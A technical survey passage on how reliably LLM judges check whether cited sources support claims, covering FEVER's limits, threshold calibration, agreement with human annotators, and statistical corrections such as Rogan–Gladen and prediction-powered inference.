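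Resistance to misleading evidence can be useful in fact-checking, where the goal is to find out whether a claim is true. Sun and colleagues count it as a strength, and their prompt allowed models to use their own knowledge. When a model consistently gave the right verdict without evidence, they showed it evidence altered to support the opposite verdict. DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict in 72% of these cases and Llama 3 8B in 30%. A citation judge should change its verdict in all of them, so a model that does well at fact-checking may do poorly at judging citations.

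The seven models also often stayed wrong after seeing accurate evidence, correcting their consistent errors in only 25 to 44% of cases. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, found similar behaviour in judges that decided which new facts a model should learn. The judges rejected some correct, sourced updates because they conflicted with what the judges had learned earlier. A citation judge that did the same would reject good citations for recent news.

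### Judges that follow labels and appearances

A judge can also rely on how well referenced an answer looks. Ahmed and colleagues had three LLM judges rate the verifiability of clinical answers from three systems on a scale of 1 to 5. One system attached PubMed records that the team had verified, and the other two gave no verifiable citations. The judges rated all three systems between 4.34 and 4.59. The team then gave the judges a report showing which PubMed records existed and whether they were relevant. The ratings of the two systems without verifiable citations fell to 1.38 and 1.43, while the system with verified records was rated 4.65.

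In the first round, the judges gave high ratings even though they had no source texts and so could not have checked the citations properly. The second round shows that they could follow a report, but not that they could have checked the citations themselves.

A wrong label can mislead newer models even when they have the relevant texts. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some runs they also saw a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

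| Judge | Replaced standards caught without the line, of 24 | Caught with the line, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had some reason to trust what looked like an official record. When the team presented the line as an unverified note, the first three judges again caught most of the cases it had made them miss, but they also wrongly flagged more standards that were still in force. Checking whether a document is current differs from checking whether it supports a claim, but citation prompts often contain similar labels, such as a source's reputation or a search engine's relevance score. The evaluator can leave these labels out, or run the irrelevant-passage test with and without them to see whether they change the verdicts.

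## Whether a score on FEVER carries over to real citations

A judge that carefully checks every FEVER claim against its passage can still do badly on real citations. Sentences with citations are longer than FEVER's claims, their evidence is harder to find, and bad citations are often much harder to tell from good ones.

### How real citations differ from FEVER pairs

FEVER's claims average about nine words and state one fact, while sentences with citations often state several. In one answer from TREC 2024, a sentence covers the 11-year age gap between Taylor Swift and John Mayer, Mayer's reputation as a playboy, the strain these put on the relationship, and Swift's feeling that she had been taken advantage of. One of the cited passages mentions only the age gap and the reputation. GPT-4o and the human annotator both called this partial support.

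Each extra fact in a claim gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge correctly confirms a supported fact 95% of the time, with independent errors. It would accept 95% of supported claims with one fact, but only 86% of those with three. A less thorough judge errs in the other direction. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and so was too quick to rate the sentence as fully supported.

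The evidence for a FEVER claim is usually one or two sentences, while a real citation may point to a long web page or a whole court opinion. *Is this Citation on Point?* draws this contrast and adds that whether a legal citation supports a claim can depend on analogy or on the scope of a court's ruling.

FEVER's unsupported claims also differ from those found with real citations. In its test set, half of the unsupported claims contradict the evidence. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025), three judges compared 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro with the transcripts and descriptions of the YouTube videos it cited. They found few outright contradictions. Most of the claims they rejected exaggerated what the video conveyed or added specific details it did not contain.

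FEVER also has no label for partial support, so it does not test how a judge handles partially supported claims. How the judge handles them can noticeably change a citation score, because TREC's annotators chose "partial support" for about a quarter of the pairs they assessed without help.

### A threshold that missed harder negatives

Goo and colleagues measured how much one of these differences matters. Their judge, AttrScore-3B, scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim. A person reviews the citations with low scores. The team wanted a threshold that would catch a chosen share of the unsupported citations, such as 90%.

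They set it by split-conformal calibration, a method that needs labelled examples but makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and have the judge score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest: s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎.
3. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through. For a 90% catch rate, α is 0.1.
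4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Set the threshold τ = s₍ₖ₎, and flag every citation that scores τ or less.

With 25 unsupported citations and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 23.4, which rounds up to k = 24, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as those 25, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 26 among the 26 scores. It falls at or below the threshold in 24 of those 26 cases, so the chance of catching it is about 92%.

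The "+ 1" matters in small samples. In the team's simulations with 25 citations, the formula caught 92% of new negatives on average, while taking the 90th percentile of the scores caught 85%. With 200 citations, the two methods gave almost the same result.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular threshold can do worse. In theory, a threshold set on 200 negatives for a 90% target will usually catch 86 to 94% of new negatives. With 25 negatives, the range is about 80 to 99%.

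The team calibrated the threshold on QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers in which people marked the passages that support each answer. The negatives were other passages from the same papers. On QASA pairs kept aside for testing, the thresholds caught the intended share. The team then applied them to SciFact's 71 human-labelled unsupported pairs:

| Target | Threshold | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact (95% interval) |
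|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% (26–48%) |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% (33–55%) |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% (49–71%) |

The formula assumes that new negatives resemble the ones used for calibration, but here they did not. AttrScore gave QASA's negatives an average score of 0.20 and SciFact's an average of 0.50, so most of SciFact's negatives scored above the 90% threshold.

Raising the threshold to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate on SciFact, though the team seems to have measured this on the same 71 pairs that determined the new threshold. It would also mean much more reviewing. The old threshold flagged about 3% of the citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2, the two audited systems, while the new one would flag about 46%. If 10 of every 100 citations were unsupported, a reviewer would have to read 46 to find nine of them. AttrScore's average score for SciFact's supported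 claims was also 0.83, so the new threshold would flag many good citations. A better threshold can't fix this, because the judge does not separate supported from unsupported claims well enough.

SciFact's negatives are claims contradicted by closely related evidence, which the team considers nearly the hardest case. Real unsupported citations probably fall between the two datasets in difficulty. If so, the QASA threshold would catch between 37% and 90% of them.

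The team did not test FEVER, but a threshold set on FEVER claims paired with random pages would have the same weakness. The problem might be worse with FEVER, since QASA's negatives at least came from the right paper.

To adapt the threshold to a new system, the team recommends labelling at least 200 of that system's flagged citations and recalculating. But the *n* in the formula counts only unsupported citations, so 200 labels may provide far fewer than 200 useful scores. The sample also needs to include citations that the judge accepted. If the old threshold decided which citations were flagged, they all score at or below it, and a new threshold calculated from them alone can never be higher, even if many unsupported citations score above the old one.

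Judges with similar results on a control set may also flag different citations in practice. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI ranked SciFact's pairs about equally well. But based on the published shares, they flagged about 13, 20 and 53 of the same 300 citations from AI-written answers. AttrScore and GPT-4o both flagged only about five of the same citations. Nobody labelled the 300 citations by hand, so it is unclear which judge was most accurate.

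### GPT-4o and human annotators at TREC

The largest comparison on real system output comes from TREC 2024, where NIST's annotators worked under two conditions. On 22 topics, they labelled 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdict. On another 14 topics, they saw its verdict for each of 4,165 pairs and could change it. With three possible labels, GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on 56% of pairs in the first condition and 72% in the second. The difference in topics may explain some of the increase, but the increase is still a good reason not to show annotators the judge's verdict.

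GPT-4o was more lenient than the annotators. When the annotators worked without seeing its verdicts, they found no support in 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. The most common disagreement, in 15% of all pairs, was over passages that GPT-4o labeled partial support and the annotators labeled no support. Thakur and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to label a passage "partial" when it shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it.

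If partial support counts as "not supported", those disagreements disappear. The published percentages then imply that GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about 74% of the time when they worked without its verdicts, with a kappa of about 0.47. GPT-4o accepted roughly 75% of the citations that the annotators considered fully supported and 27% of the rest.

Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were actually annotator mistakes. For example, an annotator marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave those ages. An independent person re-read a sample of the disagreements and, for pairs labelled without GPT-4o's help, agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the original annotator on 31%. GPT-4o's true error rates on this material are therefore probably lower than the comparison suggests, though only one person did the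 re-reading.

When partial support counted for half credit, GPT-4o ranked the competing systems much as the annotators did. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was above 0.79, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 90% of pairs of systems. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare systems that differ widely and still give the wrong percentage for each.

### Eight judges on a report with planted errors

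For their Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, Leung and colleagues had eight judges assess 624 citations in one long report on 25 topics. The team had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or exaggerating a figure. The judges' kappas on whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

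The two judges at the ends of that second range had almost the same kappa. The last three columns below are calculated from the published F1 scores and error rates:

| Judge | Kappa | Supported citations accepted | Unsupported citations accepted | Share of all citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 82% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 53% | 2% | 12% |

According to the gold labels, 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. GPT-5.4-mini would have overestimated this share and GPT-OSS-120B underestimated it. The evaluator could not have told the direction of either error from kappa or F1.

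The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest planted errors, such as a wrong attribution or a mixture of true and false elements, and nearly all of the negated claims. Leung and colleagues conclude that excessive strictness is the main problem, but that isn't true of GPT-5.4-mini. By the same calculation, it wrongly accepted about 71 citations and wrongly rejected about 21, because there were far more unsupported citations than supported ones.

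Six models voted on each citation to produce the gold labels, and a human reviewer then checked all the votes and settled the 115 cases in which the models disagreed about support. Two of these models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for support on the full set (0.750), but on the disputed cases it scored 0.672, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had not voted, scored 0.780. This could mean that the labels favour models that helped produce them. It could also be a selection effect, since a voter is bound to be wrong more often in cases where the voters disagreed.

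### Claims that go further than their source

A cited passage can be on topic and nearly support a claim that is still too strong. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called ForceBench. Each item pairs a passage with two claims, one that the passage supports and one that goes slightly too far. For example, a passage gives the number of people each Ebola patient infects as around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim gives it as exactly 2.0. In other items, the stronger claim changes "may" to "will", a correlation to a cause, a finding about children to one about all patients, or an old figure to a current one.

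Two research assistants independently reviewed all 433 candidate items, with a kappa of 0.78 before they resolved their differences. The main test used 198 pairs of claims and four judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. A judge got a pair right only if it rated the supported claim higher than the stronger one.

With an ordinary prompt about support, the judges failed on 47.2% of items. When the prompt asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the claim's wording, they failed on 24.5%. The failure rate was also 24.5% with a shorter prompt that did not list the kinds of exaggeration, but it was 50.9% with a prompt that listed irrelevant criteria. The improvement therefore seems to come from asking about strength, and evaluators can add that instruction to their own prompts.

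A tie counts as a failure, so these figures are not false acceptance rates. A judge that rejects both claims fails the item even though it was right to reject the stronger one. To get the usual error rates from ForceBench, an evaluator can treat each item as two separate pairs, one supported and one not.

FEVER's writers made some claims more specific or more general, but its annotators needed only strong reason to believe a claim to label it as supported. A judge can meet that standard and still accept "will" where the source has "may".

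### Contradicted and missing claims in legal citations

Lawyers often follow a citation with a short note on what the court decided. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used a language model to write 3,396 notes of this kind about decisions of New York's highest court. Half contradict the decision, a quarter are supported, and a quarter contain something the decision does not mention. Seven models then compared each note with the full decision:

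| Judge | Contradicted claims accepted | Missing claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven | 4.3% | 15.4% |

Every judge accepted missing claims more often than contradicted ones, although the difference is tiny for Gemini 3 Flash. The hardest kind of missing claim mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cites. The judges labeled these claims correctly 72% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 only 24%. A FEVER control set in which most negatives are refuted claims would hide this weakness.

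The model that wrote the notes also determined their labels. It appears to have been Gemini 3 Flash, which then did best as a judge. Some labels are debatable. One note describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision names only the section of the traffic law that covers this offence, so the label is "not found". Most judges accepted the note, presumably because they knew the law. Accepting it was an error under a strict rule, but a lawyer might well consider the citation adequate.

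*Is this Citation on Point?* altered real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. When it replaced the cited case with one from another document, 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the errors. When it changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61% in opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. The study labeled the citations without a model, by assuming that the originals were correct and the altered ones wrong. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with 84 to 88% of the labels.

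In one example, the original citation supports the point that statements must be analysed in context. The altered citation leads to a different page of the same ruling, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and justified its decision with a quotation that isn't on the page. In about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" the point. An evaluator can catch some of these errors by using a program to search the passage for any text the judge quotes.

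A stricter prompt instructed the models to check that quoted words appear on the cited page and not to accept a citation merely because it is on topic. For court opinions, the models then caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages, but all 14 configurations also rejected more good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 went from catching 37% of the wrong pages to 52%, while the share of good citations it rejected rose only from 4% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from catching 59% to 78%, but the share of good citations it rejected tripled from 12% to 36%. Whether the stricter prompt is worth using can therefore depend on the judge.

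Judges can also do well on citations that a system generated itself. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a legal expert labelled a sample of the citations in Chinese legal research reports. The average kappa between the judge's labels and the expert's was 0.82, although that average includes labels for whether the source exists, which is easier to determine than whether it supports the claim.

### Labelling a sample of the target system's citations

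These results vary so much with the material that an evaluator can't work out a judge's error rates on a particular system from the judge's FEVER score. To estimate those rates, the evaluator needs human labels for some of that system's citations.

A purely random sample wastes effort if most citations are good. If 10% are unsupported, 300 labels will include only about 30 negatives. Running the judge on all the citations first and then oversampling those likely to be bad is more efficient. The sample should include citations the judge rejected, but it also needs plenty that the judge accepted, because these contain all its false acceptances. Within the accepted group, the evaluator can oversample citations that a second judge rejects or whose wording has little in common with the source. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found that claims that shared less vocabulary with the video were more likely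 to be unsupported, according to their judges.

The evaluator must then correct for this uneven sampling. Suppose a judge accepts 1,800 of a system's 2,000 citations and rejects 200, and people label 200 of the accepted ones and 100 of the rejected ones. All the numbers are invented:

| Judge's verdict | Citations | Labelled | Supported in sample | Unsupported in sample | Estimated supported | Estimated unsupported |
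|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,800 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Rejected | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 140 |

In the labelled sample, the judge rejected 70 of 90 unsupported citations, a specificity of 78%. But each accepted citation in the sample represents nine citations, while each rejected one represents only two. With the sample weighted accordingly, the judge rejected 140 of about 320 unsupported citations, a specificity of 44%. Its weighted sensitivity was 96% (1,620 of 1,680), compared with 86% in the unweighted sample.

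The estimate of 44% is rough. Finding 20 unsupported citations among 200 accepted ones is consistent with a true share of 7 to 15%, and that uncertainty alone puts the specificity between 34 and 54%. If people label 600 accepted citations and find the same share, the range narrows to about 38 to 50%. In a case like this, labeling more accepted citations helps more than labeling more rejected ones.

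Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also balanced their sample by a judge's verdict. One annotator labelled 101 claims, about half of which Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. Gemini 3 Flash had rejected all 46 claims that the annotator considered unsupported, so its specificity in this sample was 100%. But the annotator read only about 50 of the accepted claims, so up to 7% of all accepted claims could still be unsupported. If the judge rejected 5% of the claims overall, it could have missed more unsupported claims than it caught. In *Verifiable by Construction*, both annotators likewise confirmed all 30 of the judge's verdicts of full support, but a sample that small allows an error rate of up to 11% among such verdicts.

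Human annotators and the judge must also read the same text. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, checked the citations of a legal question-answering system and required a kappa of at least 0.55 between their judge and a human reader. On a sample of 65 claims, the kappa was below this threshold. Much of the disagreement was about whether a web page was available, which can change between visits. On the 35 claims where neither the judge nor the reader reported an unavailable page, the kappa was 0.52, still slightly too low. Two models from different companies had reached 0.68 with each other on a separate sample, so agreement between models would have been a misleading substitute for agreement with a person. Yuan and Wang therefore used their scores only to compare systems. Saving the text given to the judge and showing it to the annotators would prevent disagreements caused by changing pages.

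The annotators should work in pairs and without seeing the judge's verdict, as in an audit of FEVER's labels. They should mark partial support separately, even if it will count as "not supported", and note what is missing from each unsupported citation. Taking only a few citations from each answer also helps, because errors within an answer are often related.

With these labels, the evaluator can compare the judge's error rates on the target system with those on FEVER. If the judge rejects 86% of FEVER's negatives but only 44% of the system's, it has a problem that the FEVER test did not reveal. The annotators' notes can help explain the gap, for instance if most of the misses are long sentences with one unsupported detail. Any claim about the judge's accuracy on this system should be based on its error rates there, not those on FEVER.

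### What FEVER still adds

FEVER is still useful as a quick, repeatable test. If a programming error cut off every passage after the first few words, the judge would reject FEVER claims that it used to accept, and the evaluator would know that something was wrong with the judge. On the target system's citations, the only sign of the error would be a low score, which could just as well mean that the system cites badly.

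An evaluator can detect that a company has changed the model behind the judge by running the same FEVER pairs before each evaluation and comparing the verdicts one by one. Some variation between runs is normal, but if two runs of the old version differ on 2% of pairs and the latest run differs from them on 8%, the judge has probably changed, even if it agrees with FEVER's labels as often as before.

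Rerunning the judge on FEVER can also help explain a change in a system's score. If the share of accepted citations falls from 80% to 70% while the judge's FEVER verdicts stay the same, the citations have probably become worse or harder to judge. If the FEVER verdicts have shifted too, the evaluator should investigate the judge before attributing the drop to the system.

When a judge does well on FEVER and badly on the target system, altered FEVER pairs can help find the reason. Joining two supported claims about the same subject produces a longer supported sentence, and joining a supported claim to one labeled "not enough info" produces a partly supported sentence that the judge should reject. The evaluator can also show the judge the article's whole introduction instead of the evidence sentences. If only one of these changes causes a large drop in accuracy, the evaluator has a likely cause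 and can adjust the prompt to address it.

FEVER can also save money when an evaluator is choosing between several judges. A judge that fails on FEVER's short claims is unlikely to do well on longer ones, so the evaluator can drop it before paying people to label citations. Once the citations are labelled, the evaluator can store some of them with their page text and add them to the FEVER pairs in the remaining judge's regular test. Unlike FEVER's short passages, these citations can reveal faults that occur only with long documents.

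## How judge errors raise or lower reported citation correctness

A judge's two kinds of mistake push a citation score in opposite directions. Each unsupported citation that the judge accepts raises the score, and each supported citation that it rejects lowers it. The net effect depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity and on the true share of supported citations:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

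Suppose a system produces 1,000 citations, of which 700 support their claims. A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% accepts 665 of the 700 good citations and 90 of the 300 bad ones, so the reported citation correctness is 75.5%. A strict judge with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97% accepts 525 good citations and 9 bad ones, which gives 53.4%. A reader who saw these two scores in different papers would probably think they came from two very different systems.

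The lenient judge was wrong about 125 citations, accepting 90 bad ones and rejecting 35 good ones. Its score is only 5.5 percentage points too high because the 35 wrong rejections offset 35 of the wrong acceptances. A judge can therefore produce a nearly correct score and still be a poor tool for deciding which citations to delete.

### Where the errors cancel

The reported share is exactly right when the judge wrongly accepts as many citations as it wrongly rejects:

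(1 − specificity) × (1 − true share) = (1 − sensitivity) × true share

Solving for the true share gives the break-even point:

break-even share = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates the true share of supported citations when that share is below the judge's break-even point, and understates it when the share is above. The break-even point is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%, for the lenient judge and 0.03 / 0.28, or about 11%, for the strict judge.

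| True share | Lenient judge reports | Strict judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | 10.2% |
| 40% | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| 70% | 75.5% | 53.4% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 71.4% |

The lenient judge inflates the scores of the worst systems most, because they have more bad citations that it can wrongly accept. It raises the score of a system with 10% support by 26.5 points and lowers the score of one with 95% support by about 3 points. The strict judge scores the 10% system almost correctly but lowers the 95% system's score by more than 23 points.

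Whether a judge looks lenient or strict therefore depends partly on what share of the citations support their claims. In the benchmark of Leung and colleagues, 18.4% did, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 26% and so looked lenient. With its error rates there, its reported share would equal the true share at about 44%, its break-even point. At the same error rates, it would report about 62% for a system with 70% support and look strict. Leung and colleagues publish the difference between each judge's share and the gold share as "pass-rate drift", but an evaluator can't apply that figure to a system with a different true share.

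### Comparing two systems

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, the formula gives a simple result for the gap between them:

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad citations equally often. The lenient judge has a J of 0.65, so it reduces a true gap of 10 points, between 80% and 70%, to a reported gap of 6.5 points. The better system still scores higher, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. An evaluator would need about twice as many citations to detect the difference with this judge as with a perfect one.

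Judge errors can reverse the ranking of two systems if the judge makes more mistakes on one than on the other. Suppose 70% of system A's citations and 75% of system B's support their claims. A's unsupported claims mostly exaggerate the cited source slightly, and the judge rejects only 60% of them. B's mostly cite irrelevant pages, and the judge rejects 80%. If the judge's sensitivity is 95% on both systems, the measured citation correctness is 78.5% for A and 76.3% for B, which places A above B.

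Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but it appeared 12.7 points lower in one judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower in the other's. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. One had a J of 0.09 on them and 0.38 on Qwen's. The same arithmetic applies to checking citations, although that is a different task from grading exam answers.

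### Strict and lenient judges in practice

Goo and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can change a citation score. Four open models answered scientific questions, either in the style of the research tools OpenScholar and PaperQA2 or without a retrieval system, and five judges checked the citations. The share of citations that a judge called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Part of that range reflects the answers themselves, since the lowest figure comes from the answers without retrieval. On any one set of answers, the strictest judge's figure was three to six times the most lenient judge's.

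Three of the judges checked the same 300 cited sentences, but the share they labeled unsupported still ranged from 4.3% with AttrScore-3B to 17.7% with DeBERTa-NLI.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human annotators at TREC 2024. Among the pairs that the annotators labelled without its help, GPT-4o rated 46% as fully supported, while the annotators rated 41% that way. When partial support earns half credit, as in Thakur and colleagues' scoring, the scores are 64% for GPT-4o and 53% for the annotators, though annotator mistakes may explain some of the difference.

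Judges can also be stricter than people. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's study of YouTube citations, one annotator labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the annotator considered supported. The team thinks the model applied the rule against overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did.

The direction of a judge's error can also change with what it is asked to grade. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and three people graded a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's scores for correctness were on average 0.20 higher than the people's. For whether the source text supported the answer, the averages differed by less than 0.04. A judge's leniency on correctness is therefore weak evidence that it will be lenient on support.

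### Correcting the reported share

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first formula for the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (0.755 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 70% for the lenient judge and (0.534 − 0.03) / 0.72 = 70% for the strict judge.

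*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires a judge that does better than random guessing. If a judge accepts good and bad citations equally often, the denominator, J, is zero. When J is small but nonzero, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator.

Those errors come from two samples. The judge has read a limited number of citations, and people have labelled a limited number of pairs from which the evaluator estimated sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine both sources in one interval. Write R for the reported share of *n* citations and T for the corrected share. Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ supported and m₀ unsupported pairs. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is

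T ± 1.96 × √( R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The adjustments pull each estimated rate slightly towards one half and shift the centre of the interval a little.

Suppose the evaluator has 200 supported and 200 unsupported citations from an earlier version of the same system, and the lenient judge classified 190 of the supported and 140 of the unsupported ones correctly. It then accepts 755 of 1,000 citations from the new version. With the adjustments, the interval runs from 64% to 76%. An ordinary interval around the raw score would run from about 73% to 78% and exclude the true share of 70%. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true shares and found that the ordinary interval almost never contained the true share except near the break-even point. Their adjusted interval contained it about 95% of the time.

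Running the judge on more citations shrinks only the first term under the root. Even with unlimited citations, the interval in this example would extend about 4.5 points each way, and only more human labels could narrow it further. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels between supported and unsupported pairs. The share of supported pairs should rise with the system's score, because the judge's errors on supported citations then matter more. For the lenient judge here, the rule gives about four unsupported pairs for every five supported ones.

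### Labels from the system's own citations

If people have labelled a random sample of the citations being scored, the evaluator can correct the judge's score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. This method, called prediction-powered inference, measures how much higher or lower the judge scores the labelled sample than people do and subtracts that difference from the judge's score on the remaining citations.

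Suppose people label a random 200 of the same 1,000 citations and find 138 supported (69%), while the judge accepts 148 of those 200 (74%). On the other 800, the judge accepts 607 (75.9%). Subtracting the judge's 5-point excess on the labelled sample from 75.9% gives a corrected share of 70.9%.

A tuned version relies on the judge only as far as its verdicts have proved informative:

true share = share supported in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's share on the rest − judge's share on the labelled sample)

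With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula is the ordinary version. For this judge and these sample sizes, the best λ is about 0.59, which gives 70.1%. The labelled sample happened to contain slightly fewer accepted citations than the rest, so the formula raises the human figure slightly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They proved that with large random samples the tuned version has the smallest error, followed by the ordinary version and then Rogan–Gladen. Their variance formulas give these approximate margins for the example:

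| Method | 95% margin with 200 labels |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 8.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.4 points |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | ± 5.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 5.0 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of the sample they mark as supported, which is 69%. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before their method can beat human labels alone, even if the judge reads unlimited citations.

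The difference was larger on real data. Chen and colleagues used people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, labelled a tenth of them and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which leaves almost any answer possible. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

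But prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled pairs have a different share of supported claims from the citations being scored. In a FEVER test set, only a third of the claims are supported, but the lenient judge would accept about 52%, which is 18 points too many. Subtracting 18 points from 75.5% gives 57%, far below the true 70%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 70%, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers changed.

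The tuned method is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the system's own citations. Rogan–Gladen is useful when they come from somewhere else, such as an older version of the system, but it relies on an easily violated assumption.

### When the error rates change

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the proportions of supported and unsupported citations change, as long as the judge's error rate within each class stays the same.

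That can happen even if the judge treats every citation consistently, because "not supported" covers several kinds of failure. The invented judge from earlier rejects 97% of refuted claims and 75% of claims without enough information, and accepts 90% of supported ones. On a control set with equal numbers of both kinds of negative, its specificity is 86%. If it then scores a system with 70% support, whose bad citations include 25 cases of missing evidence for each contradiction, its specificity is about 76% and it reports 70.2% support. Correcting that figure with the control set's 86% specificity raises it to 74%, which is further from the true 70%.

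One remedy is to estimate error rates and correct the score separately within each group, as Lee and colleagues suggest for traits such as answer length. An evaluator could do this for short and long passages, or for simple and compound claims. This method doesn't work directly for contradictions and missing evidence, because nobody knows which unlabelled citations belong to which group.

The results of Goo and colleagues show how badly the assumption can fail. They published the judges' error rates on SciFact and the share of the 300 deployed citations that three of them accepted, and applying the correction to these figures gives impossible answers:

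| Judge | Sensitivity on SciFact | False acceptance rate on SciFact | Deployed citations accepted | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-NLI | 24.8% | 2.8% | 82.3% | 361% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 8.4% | 93.3% | 226% |
| AttrScore-3B | 89.8% | 46.5% | 95.7% | 114% |

The share of citations a judge accepts is a weighted average of its sensitivity and its false acceptance rate, so it must lie between the two. At the rates measured on SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI could accept at most about 25% of any set of citations. It accepted 82% of the deployed citations, so at least one of its rates must have been 82% or higher on them. The sample is too small to give exact rates, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

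A change in the judge's settings might explain the difference between the SciFact results and those on the deployed citations. The paper describes one procedure for reading passages but does not state the score above which DeBERTa-NLI accepted a claim in either case, so the cut-off may have differed.

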